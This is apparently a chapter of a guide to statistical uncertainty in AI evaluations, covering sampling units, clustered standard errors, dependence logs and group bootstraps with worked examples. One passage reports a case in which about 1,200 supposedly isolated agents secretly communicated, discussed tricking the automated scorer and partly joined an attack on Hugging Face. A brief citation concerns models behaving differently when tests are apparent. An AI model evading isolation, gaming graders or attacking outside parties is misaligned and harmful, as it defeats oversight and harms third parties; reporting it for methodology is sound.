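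### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full text of NIST's guide AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. The guide compares ways of estimating both, using simulations and the results of 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

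On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found that the usual standard error gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much wider intervals than necessary for benchmark accuracy. This is because the usual standard error includes differences in difficulty between questions, which do not matter if the questions are fixed. Running each question several times lets the analyst separate those differences from the chance variation between attempts. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

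For generalized accuracy, the narrowest intervals came from a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that gives each question its own randomly drawn difficulty. The model requires more assumptions than simple averaging, but analysts can check some of them against the data. The usual standard error still assumes that questions are independent. In a benchmark such as DROP, several questions share a passage, so a claim about new passages requires the passage as the sampling unit.

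The sampling unit can be much larger than the item being scored. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LibraryDesignBench, which tests how well an agent writes a software library for other agents to use. Each agent writes three libraries for each of 15 tasks. Three other agents then use every library to solve a set of programming problems, which gives 2,178 scored programs per designer. A flaw in one library can spoil many of those programs, so Orlanski and colleagues count a library and its entire evaluation as one observation. This leaves 45 observations for each designer.

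They treat the 15 tasks as fixed. The standard error comes only from differences between the three libraries written for the same task:

standard error = (1/15) × √( sum over tasks of s² / 3 )

where s² is the variance of a task's three library scores. For the model Claude Fable 5.1, the score was 47.5 and the 95% interval ran from 46.4 to 48.5. The interval describes what would happen if the same evaluation ran again. An interval for new library-design tasks would probably be wider, because results varied a good deal between tasks. In the programming language Haskell, for example, about 70% of the combinations of designer and task scored lower with the agent-written libraries than with no library at all.

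### Rankings that more tasks hardly improve

A leaderboard can support a claim about complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, or about the models alone. The Stanford-led study by Hardy and colleagues shows how much this choice matters. Their measure of reliability is higher when a ranking would change less under new test conditions. For models tested on t tasks with s scaffolds, it is

reliability = V(model) / [ V(model) + V(model × task) / t + V(model × scaffold) / s + V(rest) / (t × s) ]

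V(model) is the variance of the models' underlying ability. The next two components measure how much the models' relative performance depends on the task and on the scaffold, and V(rest) is the remaining variation. Adding tasks reduces the two terms divided by t but not V(model × scaffold) / s, just as adding runs does not reduce the variation between environments.

The nine benchmarks in their main analysis had only two or three scaffolds each. Reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Online-Mind2Web, which tests web navigation with 300 tasks, had the lowest value, and an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Reliability for ranking complete systems ranged from 0.935 to 0.994, because the scaffold's contribution is then part of what the ranking should measure. The benchmarks are therefore far more reliable for choosing between finished products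 than for choosing a model to build on.

With so few scaffolds, the estimates of their effects are imprecise. Hardy and colleagues estimated how well two scaffolds would agree in ranking the same models, and for Online-Mind2Web the estimate was 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). The formula shows that more tasks cannot compensate for too few scaffolds, but the exact size of the problem on any one benchmark is much less certain. For claims about agents' work in general, using more benchmarks helped more than using longer ones. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

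### Sampling design or correlated errors

Economists disagree about whether correlation within groups is in itself a reason to widen an interval. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that it is not. In their framework, grouping is a reason to widen the interval if researchers sampled whole groups from a larger set of groups, or if they assigned treatment to whole groups.

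Suppose the 12 environments are the only ones of interest, and evaluators draw 1,200 scenarios at random from a very long list that covers all 12 equally, then run each scenario once. Two runs in the same environment still have a correlation of 0.1. But each draw selects its environment independently of the others, so the 1,200 outcomes are independent and the ordinary margin of 2.6 points is correct. Grouping the runs by environment would widen the margin to about 8.6 points. In the actual data set, someone chose the 12 environments first. If they represent a larger set of environments, the evaluators sampled whole groups, and grouping by environment is right.

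There are cases in between. If the tested environments are a random share q of all the environments of interest, the variance is a weighted average:

variance = q × (variance with environments fixed) + (1 − q) × (variance with environments random)

Abadie and colleagues derive this for treatment effects, and it also holds for the average here. If a company uses 24 environments and the evaluators tested a random 12, then q = 0.5 and the margin is 8.1 points. q cannot be estimated from the scores, because they don't show how many environments were left out.

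In an earlier version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated a population of 10 million units in 100 groups. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half the groups and lowered it by 1 in the others. The simulation repeatedly drew about 100,000 units at random from the whole population and assigned the treatment at random. Ordinary standard errors averaged 0.007 and gave 95% coverage. Grouped standard errors averaged 0.051, and their intervals almost always contained the true effect. If the 100 groups had been a random draw from 1,000, the grouped standard errors would have been correct for the same data.

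When evaluators compare two conditions, the sampling unit depends on how they assign them. If they switch on a new tool for every run in six environments and leave it off in the other six, the sampling unit is the environment. If they toss a coin for each run to decide whether the tool is on, the sampling unit is the run, provided the claim is limited to the tested environments. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review for economists, recommends grouping at the level of independent assignment when in doubt, and notes that this level is easier to determine than the level at which errors are correlated.

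MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, take the older, model-based view. They treat the data as one outcome of a random process that would produce different shocks if repeated. If a shock affects a whole group, its members' errors are correlated and the interval must allow for this, even if the researchers sampled individuals at random. In one of their examples, the unobserved quality of a teacher affects every pupil in a class. This view can account for causes that nobody sampled or assigned, such as a slow server in one environment during the campaign, but the analyst has to know which errors are correlated.

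Deeb and de Chaisemartin (2019), in *Clustering and External Validity in Randomized Controlled Trials*, show that the two views apply to different questions. They consider a trial that gives cash grants to randomly chosen farmers in several villages, where each village has its own weather that season. Ordinary standard errors are suitable for the effect of the grant given the weather that occurred, while the effect averaged over the weather that might have occurred calls for standard errors grouped by village. The choice changed a conclusion when they re-analysed an experiment on rainfall insurance in 37 Indian villages, where two treatments had significant effects without grouping but only one did with it.

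They also distinguish shocks, which happen during the experiment, from lasting features of a village. In the running data set, the variance of 0.021 between environments could include both. Suppose 0.005 of it comes from temporary conditions, such as server load, that vary independently between environments. A claim about the same 60 scenarios on another date then has a margin of 4.6 points instead of 2.2. The analyst cannot tell from one campaign how much of the 0.021 is temporary, because each environment had only one set of conditions.

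Many analysts avoid these questions by always using the coarsest groups available. Cameron and Miller describe this as the consensus among economists, as long as enough groups remain. A good argument for it is that groups that are too large usually only reduce precision, by allowing for covariances that may be zero, while groups that are too small leave out real covariances and so produce false positives. MacKinnon and colleagues report that these false positives become more frequent as the groups grow, but also warn that a small number of coarse groups can make standard errors too small. A more cautious rule is to compute the standard error at every level and use the largest. There are also formal tests for the level of grouping.

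The loss of precision can be severe. Abadie and colleagues estimated the association between college attendance and earnings for 2.6 million Americans. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012 and the one grouped by state was 0.0269. Their method, which accounts for the sample covering every state, gave 0.0035. Both standard choices performed poorly in simulations based on the same data. Nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 47% of the time with ordinary standard errors and 100% with grouped ones, compared with 97% for their method.

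For an AI evaluation, the coarsest-group rule is a sensible default when a report doesn't specify its claim, since readers will probably apply the result to new environments. It is a bad rule for a developer who reruns the same scenarios after an update. The margin of 9.9 points is then more than four times as wide as it should be, so a real fall of 5 points could be mistaken for chance variation.

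### Benchmarks that nobody sampled

Developers usually choose benchmark tasks by judgement rather than at random, as Orlanski and colleagues did when they selected libraries for their age, complexity and number of design decisions. A claim about new tasks then refers to an imagined population, most defensibly the tasks that the same selection process would produce if repeated many times. Hardy and colleagues define their population this way, as draws from each benchmark's construction and grading process. They add that a result that generalizes to similar benchmark tasks may still not represent real-world use.

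Analysts can make the imagined population more concrete by describing the selection rule in enough detail for another team to apply it, and by listing the candidates they rejected and why. If a list of candidates exists, it is better to draw from it at random. Twelve environments drawn at random from a list of 200 applications support a claim about those 200, with no need to imagine a population. Analysts can also check the rule by having a second team use it to build a new batch. In the running example, if both batches of 12 environments came from the same population, their average success rates would differ by more than 14 points only 5% of the time. A larger gap would suggest that the rule does not define a single population, although a smaller one would be weak evidence that it does.

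Choosing environments by judgement can also make the interval too wide. If developers chose one environment from each of 12 kinds of software, a second set chosen the same way would resemble the first more closely than a random set would. The margin of 9.9 points is calculated as if the environments were drawn at random, so it would probably overstate the uncertainty for a population with the same mix of software.

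A margin of error does not correct for biased selection. If the developers removed every scenario that an earlier model could solve, the 70% describes only scenarios that the earlier model failed, and adding more of them won't change that. The range of conditions sampled also limits the claim. Deeb and de Chaisemartin give the example of a farming trial in a year when rainfall varied from moderate to high. Grouping by region accounts for that variation, but it cannot show whether the treatment would work in a drought. Likewise, 12 office applications provide no statistical basis for a claim about industrial control software.

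If the analyst cannot describe a plausible population, they should treat the environments and scenarios as fixed. Abadie and colleagues make a similar point about economic data that cover every US state, where there is no larger population of states. The analyst can then report 70% plus or minus 2.2 points for these 60 scenarios. Any claim that the result applies elsewhere has to rest on knowledge of the tasks, and has no margin of error.

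## Finding out what the observations share

The analyst has to examine how the evaluators produced the scores to find out which observations depend on one another, because the scores alone do not show this. Two scores may be related if they share an influence, such as a source document or a simulated user, or if one run affected the other. Good records show where either could have happened, but not how strong the effect was.

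### One row for each observation

The analyst starts with a log that has one row for each observation and one column for each thing that could have influenced it. For an agent evaluation, the columns normally include the task's source document, its template, the prompt that generated it, the user, the scenario, the state of the environment when the run began, the tools and their versions, the start time and the machine. *Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark of whether self-driving models follow instructions, links each run to the versions of its data and task source, the random seed, the model checkpoint and the attempt that counted. It does not count retries and duplicate requests as additional scenes.

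Each row of the log should be one scored outcome, even if the published result counts larger units. The result in the Claude 2 model card was a count of harmful prompts, but *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that the evaluators sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts. A log of that test needs 1,640 rows, in groups of at least five.

The entries should come from the content of the data. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026), an audit of a document-based benchmark, recommends matching each item to its source by checking the text, never by file name, and reporting the items that nobody could check. An unknown entry should count as possibly shared, because otherwise observations could be treated as independent just because their records are missing. Analysts can also infer groups from similar wording, as *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025)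 does, but they then need to test those groups.

The analyst can ignore columns for factors that the claim holds fixed. A column with the same entry in every row, such as the grader version, cannot divide the observations into groups, so causes that affect a whole campaign need separate treatment.

### Nested, crossed and linked observations

The next step is to mark every pair of rows that share a relevant entry. Here is a small invented log, separate from the data set of 1,200 runs. A sandbox is the isolated computer on which an agent works.

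| Run | Start | Scenario | Source document | Simulated user | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Refund | Shop policy | A | 1 |
| 2 | 09:00 | Refund | Shop policy | B | 2 |
| 3 | 09:10 | Exchange | Shop policy | A | 3 |
| 4 | 09:10 | Exchange | Shop policy | B | 4 |
| 5 | 09:20 | Booking | Price list | A | 4 |
| 6 | 09:20 | Booking | Price list | B | 5 |
| 7 | 09:30 | Invoice | Tax guide | A | 6 |
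| 8 | 09:30 | Invoice | Tax guide | B | 7 |

Scenarios are nested in documents, since each scenario comes from one document. Users and scenarios are crossed, since both users take part in every scenario. Run 5 used the same sandbox right after run 4, which links two runs with different documents and users. The start times add no links, because runs that started together already share a scenario.

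Eight runs form 28 pairs. The number of separate groups depends on which links the analyst counts:

| Links that count | Linked pairs | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same scenario | 4 | 4 |
| Same document | 8 | 3 |
| Same document or sandbox | 9 | 2 |
| Same document, sandbox or user | 19 | 1 |

The last row applies if the claim covers new users as well as new documents. All eight runs then form one group, although nine of the 28 pairs share no document, user or sandbox. Runs 1 and 6, for example, share none of these, but each is linked to run 2. Methods for crossed data count only the covariances of linked pairs, whereas ordinary grouping ignores which pairs in a group are linked.

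With crossed data, the factor with the highest intraclass correlation may not be the one that reduces precision the most. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether a language model's earlier verdicts in a conversation influence its later ones. Twelve models judged items from a common set of 63, which gave 8,387 measurements of bias. The intraclass correlation was 0.066 for items and 0.026 for models. Temkit put only the item correlation into Kish's formula and got an effective sample size of about 870. But the formula multiplies the correlation by the group size, and there were about 700 measurements per model and 133 per item, so the model correlation has the larger effect. Allowing for both factors reduces the effective sample size to about 300. The figure of 870 is reasonable only for a claim about those 12 models.

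Some data consist of pairs that are linked in a graph by shared items and have no natural groups. In part of *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), models compare pairs of jokes, and one joke can appear in several comparisons. A comparison of jokes A and B shares a joke with a comparison of B and C, but not with a comparison of C and D. The study therefore uses a variance estimator designed for such pairs and bases the degrees of freedom on the number of jokes, not comparisons.

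### When links join almost everything

The safest way to turn a graph into groups is to put any two observations connected by a chain of links in the same group. The number of groups can fall quickly. The 128 tasks in *2d-fet-bench* (2026), which asks models to design transistors on microscopic flakes, form 104 groups if the analyst links tasks with identical specifications, 82 if the analyst links tasks that share source images, and 61 with both kinds of link. Even the image groups could be too small, because the same physical specimen might appear under two file keys. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) started with 489 groups of related questions among 959 items, and linking items that shared a document or a source of wrong answers reduced these to 132.

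Chains can also produce one very large group. *ChainCheck* (2026), a study of tests of whether documents contain enough evidence to answer a question, linked records that had documents in common. In one of its data sets, 436 records formed 30 groups, but a single group contained 76.1% of them. The study measures this imbalance with an effective number of groups:

effective number of groups = (total observations)² / (sum of squared group sizes)

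This number is the reciprocal of the sum in Kojevnikov and Song's condition. With 76.1% of the records in one group, it cannot exceed 1.7, so the data set provides little more information about its own precision than a single group would. *ChainCheck* treats a grouped interval as informative only if this number is at least 20, no group has more than half the records, and each part of the data has at least 20 groups.

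The analyst shouldn't delete links just because they leave too few groups. The analyst can ignore a link if there is reason to think it has little effect, for example if two questions cite the same encyclopedia article but ask about unrelated facts. The report should then state that assumption. Otherwise, the analyst can use a method for linked pairs or collect data with fewer links.

### Many questions from one rule

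Generators that turn one original into many questions produce some of the largest groups. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is a multiple-choice benchmark built from 118 expert-written rules that link sensor readings from industrial equipment to maintenance actions. The generator lists every combination of readings that would trigger a rule, pairs each with a correct action, and adds wrong actions from other rules. This gave 5,180 questions of the main type, or about 44 per rule. A model that recognises a rule may get most of that rule's questions right.

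De Silva and colleagues report an average intraclass correlation of 0.896 within rules. The resulting design effect is about 40, and the effective sample size is 127 to 133, depending on the model. At 75% accuracy, accounting for this correlation increases the half-width of the 95% interval from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

The reported correlation seems too high, however. At 75% accuracy, it would require a standard deviation of about 41 points between rules, with models getting nearly all the questions right on most rules and nearly all wrong on the others. The observed standard deviation was 22 points, and only 7.3% of rule-model combinations had an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100%. Those figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500. The intervals that De Silva and colleagues calculated directly from the rule averages had an average half-width of 4.14 points,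 which fits this lower correlation.

The 0.896 may be the reliability of a rule's average over 45 questions, which statisticians also call an intraclass correlation. If the correlation between two questions from the same rule is 0.2, the reliability of the average is about 0.9. Kish's formula uses the correlation between individual questions, so using the reliability of the average instead makes the interval too wide.

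The grouping affects the leaderboard even with the lower correlation. A ranking based on resampling individual questions seemed to separate the best model from the next two, but tests on rule averages showed no significant difference between any of the four leading models.

The rules also draw on the same pool of ten prompt templates and 193 possible observations and actions, so treating them as independent assumes that this overlap has little effect. Supporting a claim about new kinds of equipment would require grouping the questions by the 16 equipment types. One type, air handling units, accounts for 58% of the questions, so the effective number of groups would be less than three.

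### Groups taken from item names

Item names are a convenient way to group observations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removes a suffix from each prompt's identifier so that paraphrases of a question count as one unit, which reduces 195 rows to 75 units in one of its measurements. This works if the names match the true sources of dependence, but the results won't show whether they do.

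In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) describe such an error in their own work. They tested whether rewording the grading instruction changes the verdicts of 25 judges, which are language models that grade text. Their 880 items cover four tasks: factual accuracy, coherence, relevance and preference. The main measure is a judge's agreement across two wordings minus its agreement with itself when it gets the same prompt twice. A value of −0.05 means rewording reduced agreement by 5 percentage points.

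An earlier version of the analysis inferred the groups from the item names, and so treated each of the 250 factual items and 130 preference items as having its own source. According to a provenance field that the script did not read, the factual items came from only 125 records and the preference items from only 68 questions. The intervals labelled as grouped by source for these two tasks were therefore ordinary item-level intervals.

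Bellibatlu and colleagues then grouped the items in all four tasks by their recorded source. This changed the averages by at most 0.001, widened the intervals by at most 0.002, and left every conclusion the same, which they could learn only by redoing the calculation. Their script now stops with an error if it cannot read an item's source record, instead of treating the item as its own source.

The grouping of the judges mattered much more. The 25 judges came from eight vendors, one of which supplied seven, and models from the same vendor often share training data and methods. Before the final analysis, Bellibatlu and colleagues had set 0.02 as the smallest loss of agreement that matters in practice. If the judges are assumed to be independent, the loss is significantly greater than 0.02 on all four tasks. Grouping them by vendor makes the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times as large, and the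 loss is then significantly greater than 0.02 only for coherence and factual accuracy. The intervals grouped by source record still exclude 0.02 on every task, but they treat the 25 judges as fixed, so conclusions about judges in general require the vendor grouping.

### Real and simulated users

Conversations with the same person tend to be alike because people have their own habits and needs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, therefore makes the user the unit of analysis even if each user contributes many events. User accounts identify people imperfectly, since one person can have several accounts and colleagues can share one.

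A few heavy users can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose 100 users supply 1,000 conversations, and conversations with the same user have a correlation of 0.2. If each user supplies ten, the effective sample size is 357. If one user supplies 505 and the other 99 supply five each, it is 19. Averaging each user's scores first and then averaging over users raises it to 279, but this estimates the success rate for the average user instead of the average conversation. The analyst has to decide which rate the claim is about.

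When several people do the same tasks, both the people and the tasks create dependence. De Silva and colleagues asked nine practitioners to answer the same 40 maintenance questions. Overall accuracy was 45%, but individual scores ranged from 25% to 67.5%, and on 12 of the questions nobody was correct. If the 360 answers were independent, the standard error would be 2.6 points, but for a claim about new people and new questions, the published counts imply at least 6 points.

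Simulated users can have more in common than their profiles suggest. *Beyond Averages* (2026) used language models to imitate shoppers in a survey. It ran 52 profiles through 12 sales promotions, five times each, for 3,120 responses per model and type of input. In some versions, the model first wrote a reasoning text for each profile and run, and the evaluators inserted that text into the prompts for all 12 promotions. Each text influenced 12 responses, and each profile influenced 60. For a claim about new profiles, the 52 profiles are the natural groups if they were chosen independently. The log should still have a column for the reasoning text, because an unusual text could shift all 12 responses in one run, although some of that shift would cancel in a comparison of two promotions.

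### Runs that affect one another

Runs can become dependent without any common source if one changes the conditions for another. An agent may leave files in a sandbox, alter a shared database or store a result in a cache that a later run reads. In the eight-run log, suppose the score of run 5 partly depends on what run 4 left behind:

Y₅ = Z + λY₄

Here Y₄ and Y₅ are the two scores, λ is the strength of the effect, and Z is the part of run 5 that is independent of runs 1 to 4. If the users are fixed under the claim, then

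Cov(Y₅, Y₁) = λ × Cov(Y₄, Y₁)

Run 5 is now related to run 1, although they have different documents and never had direct contact. One of them shares a document with run 4, which passed some of that document's influence to the other. Shared sources alone do not spread dependence this way, as runs 1 and 6 showed. Contact can therefore merge two groups that an analyst had good reason to consider separate.

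Graders can carry such effects between runs too. In Temkit's experiment, a history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts shifted the next verdict in the same direction by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. If a grader scores many runs in one conversation, its early scores can influence later ones, even for runs from different environments. Temkit's simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for each item.

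Agents can also communicate in ways the evaluators did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a case at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate during a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. In about five days they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, largely about ways to trick the automated scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

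Agents with different tasks cooperated, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that came, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinator.

An analyst who grouped these runs by task would have assumed that a discovery made on one task could not affect the score on another. The correlation between scores may have been small, but METR did not estimate it. Because the agents communicated, the analyst has no justification for treating the tasks as independent. All the runs that could reach the shared channel therefore belong in one group, unless the analyst can show that the contact did not affect their scores. Agents other than the known participants may also have been affected, because METR's data lacked a small fraction of the communication and agents could see traces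 of one another's software installations even before they exchanged messages.

Contact between agents can also change the average. Agents that exchange solutions may succeed more often than agents working alone, and a wider interval does not correct for that difference. If the claim concerns isolated agents, the evaluators need to restore the isolation and rerun the test.

Suppose the log for the 1,200 runs shows that every run had a fresh sandbox and that no two environments shared a user, document, template or cache. The 12 environments can then serve as the groups for a claim about new environments. If two environments had shared a cache, their 200 runs would form one group, leaving 11 groups. A cache shared by all 12 would leave a single group, which is too few to estimate the long-run variance.

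## Computing intervals from many independent groups

Once the analyst has used the log to identify which observations belong together, they can calculate a standard error from the differences between groups. Suppose the 12 environments, with 100 runs each, produced 37, 45, 54, 62, 67, 71, 75, 80, 84, 86, 89 and 90 successes, for the total of 840. The claim concerns new environments, so the environments are the groups. Twelve is a small number of groups for the methods below, and the figures given here do not include the corrections for having few groups.

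### The cluster-robust standard error

To get the cluster-robust standard error, the analyst subtracts the overall average from every score and adds up these deviations within each group. If T₁ to T_G are the totals for the G groups and n is the number of observations, then

standard error = (1/n) × √( T₁² + T₂² + … + T_G² )

Squaring the total of a group's deviations multiplies each deviation by itself and by every other deviation in the group. The sum of these squares across groups therefore includes all the variances and within-group covariances, but leaves out every pair of observations from different groups.

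For example, if 20 runs are split into four groups of five and 14 runs succeed, the overall success rate is 70%, or an average of 3.5 successes per group.

| Group | Successes in 5 runs | Total deviation | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +1.5 | 2.25 |
| B | 4 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 4 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 1 | −2.5 | 6.25 |

The squares add up to 9, so the standard error is √9 / 20 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. The formula for independent runs gives √(0.21 / 20) = 0.102, or 10.2 percentage points. Four groups are far too few for a real analysis, but the steps are the same with more groups.

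For the 12 environments, the totals range from −33 to +20 and their squares sum to 3,382. The standard error is √3,382 / 1,200, or 4.8 points. Deviations from an estimated average are slightly too small, so most software multiplies this by √(G / (G − 1)), which gives 5.1 points. When the groups are of equal size, this corrected standard error equals the standard deviation of the 12 success rates divided by √12.

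The same idea works for regression. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has several observations of each test item, one for each way of altering the model's internal state, and uses the general formula

Var(β̂) = (X′X)⁻¹ × ( sum over groups of X_j′ e_j e_j′ X_j ) × (X′X)⁻¹

where β̂ holds the estimated coefficients, X the explanatory variables and e_j the residuals of group j. If the only explanatory variable is a constant, X′X equals n and X_j′e_j equals the group's total deviation, which gives back the formula for an average.

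The method makes no assumption about dependence within a group, which may be strong in one environment and absent in another. It does assume that groups are independent, that there are many of them, and that none dominates. An analyst can check for dependence between groups by regrouping the data. With the variance components of the running example, the standard error is about 1.3 points with runs as the groups, 3.4 with scenarios and 5.1 with environments. The increase from 3.4 to 5.1 indicates that scenarios in the same environment are correlated, so scenarios are too small a group for this claim. Leaving out one group at a time shows how much each group affects the result. Without the weakest environment, the average rises to 73% and the standard error falls to 4.5 points, so a single environment noticeably affects both. Neither check can detect a cause that affects all 12 environments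 equally.

### Miller's figures and what followed

Social scientists had used clustered standard errors for decades before Miller brought them into language-model evaluation in 2024. The table shows the results for Anthropic's models. The last column, which is not in Miller's paper, gives the correlation within groups, calculated from Kish's formula using the average group size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Naive standard error, in points | Clustered standard error, in points | Ratio | Implied ρ |
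|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP has the largest groups, averaging 16 questions per passage, and the strongest correlation. RACE-H has about three questions per passage and little correlation. DROP's figure of 0.54 is probably somewhat too high, because passages with unusually many questions also increase the clustered error. Miller concluded that Meta's published intervals for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow, and recommended reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

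Evaluators have since adopted the method, mostly by resampling whole groups. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, cites Miller and includes a function that does this. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, judges compared 1,200 pairs of proposals from 200 sets. The six pairs in each set shared the same four proposals and background literature. Resampling sets instead of pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking of the four models was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

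### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If two models attempt the same tasks, the analyst can subtract one model's score from the other's on each task and apply the cluster-robust formula to the differences. Miller gives this version too:

standard error of the difference = (1/n) × √( D₁² + D₂² + … + D_G² )

Here D is a group's total deviation from the average difference. Suppose a second model succeeds on 10 of the 20 tasks in the four-group example.

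| Group | First model | Second model | Difference | Deviation from 1 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2 | +1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first model leads by 20 points, with a standard error of √2 / 20, or 7.1 points. Calculating a clustered standard error for each model and combining them as if the models had faced different tasks would give 22.4 points. Most of that comes from the difficulty of group D, which lowered both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

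Pairing assumes the two models were evaluated under the same conditions. If one model ran a month later with an updated grader, the effect of the update is part of every difference and does not cancel. A paired standard error larger than the unpaired one should also be checked. It means the models' scores tend to be high on different groups, which can be real, but a common cause is matching the wrong rows.

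*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compares a Qwen model before and after further training on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks. On 104 banking-support tasks, the success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points. Combining these without pairing gives a standard error of 4.5 points for the 14.5-point gain, while the published paired standard error is 1.2 points.

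The published standard error of 1.2 seems too small for a claim about new tasks. With 104 tasks, it implies a standard deviation of only 12 points in the gains across tasks. If the gains were roughly normal, about 12 tasks would have got worse after training, but 28 did. A standard deviation of about 28 points fits these counts better and gives a standard error of 2.7, which still leaves the improvement clear. The published figure may include only the chance variation between runs, which would make it suitable for a claim about these 104 tasks.

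### Resampling whole groups

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by recalculating it on many artificial data sets drawn from the real one. For grouped data, the analyst draws whole groups:

1. Draw 12 environments at random from the 12 in the data, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include every run of each environment drawn, as many times as the environment appears.
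3. Calculate the average over these runs.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the ends of a 95% interval.

In the running example, the averages have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the same as the uncorrected formula gives. Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average. It is more useful when no simple formula exists. The confidence study needed it for effects calculated as products of regression coefficients, and *What Proves You Wrong* needed it for strengths estimated from pairwise comparisons.

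An analyst who draws groups has to keep each comparison intact. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), which compares ways of giving planning information to agents, draws whole tasks with all their matched results. For some secondary comparisons, however, it draws the matched results individually. Those intervals treat results from the same task as independent, so readers can't directly compare their widths with those of the main intervals.

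The group bootstrap has the same assumptions as the cluster-robust formula, and it works badly with few groups. One analysis in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) covered conversations from only five pairings of models. Resampling pairings and then conversations within them gave intervals about 1.5 times as wide as resampling conversations alone. But resampling five groups with replacement can produce only 126 different combinations, so even the wider intervals depend heavily on which five pairings the study included.

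Methods can also disagree when the outcome is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation, using 20 items with 84 responses each. For one effect on harmful responses, the standard large-sample test gave a p-value of 0.025, while a bootstrap that resampled items gave 0.18. Some resamples contained almost no harmful responses, so the regression produced unstable standard errors. The effect still had the same sign in 99.5% of resamples, which alone would suggest a p-value of about 0.01. The study kept 0.025 as its main result. When reasonable methods disagree this much, the data are too sparse for any of these p-values to be reliable, and evaluators need more items that produce the rare outcome.

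### Resampling at several levels

A hierarchical bootstrap draws groups and then draws again within each one. For example, it may draw environments, then scenarios within each environment, then runs within each scenario. This can count the same variation twice, although it seems to copy the structure of the data more faithfully. An environment's observed success rate already varies because of its particular scenarios and runs, and drawing those again adds that variation a second time.

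Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, therefore resample only the questions, which are the top level of their data. They ask each question in many wordings and average its scores before resampling. In the running example, the correct standard error for new environments is 5.1 points. Resampling environments alone gives 4.8, and resampling at all three levels gives about 5.6.

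Resampling at lower levels can still help, because resampling a small number of units understates their variance. With five scenarios, the resampled variance is on average four-fifths of what it should be. If the claim concerns new scenarios in the 12 tested environments, the correct standard error is 2.9 points. Resampling scenarios within each environment gives 2.6, and resampling runs as well gives 2.8.

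Anglin found a similar pattern in simulations with several texts per person. The hierarchical bootstrap was more accurate than the group bootstrap when each person wrote a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when each wrote only a few. With few texts per person, chance variation between texts makes up much of the variation between people's averages, so counting it twice widens the intervals more.

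The largest application to agents so far is DigiWorld, a benchmark of 387 scenarios across 15 mobile apps. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) vary the task details, stored data, visual theme and starting screen of each scenario, and call each combination a configuration. They compute their interval by resampling scenarios within each app, then configurations, then runs. They tested this method in a simulation with 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs per configuration, using success rates based on real results.

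| Levels resampled | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Runs | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

The simulation's settings explain these results. Success rates had a standard deviation of 25 points between scenarios in the same app. With 120 scenarios, this contributes 25 / √120, or 2.3 points, to the standard error. Chance variation in the 9,720 runs contributes at most 0.5 points. An interval that includes only this chance variation therefore omits nearly all of the uncertainty.

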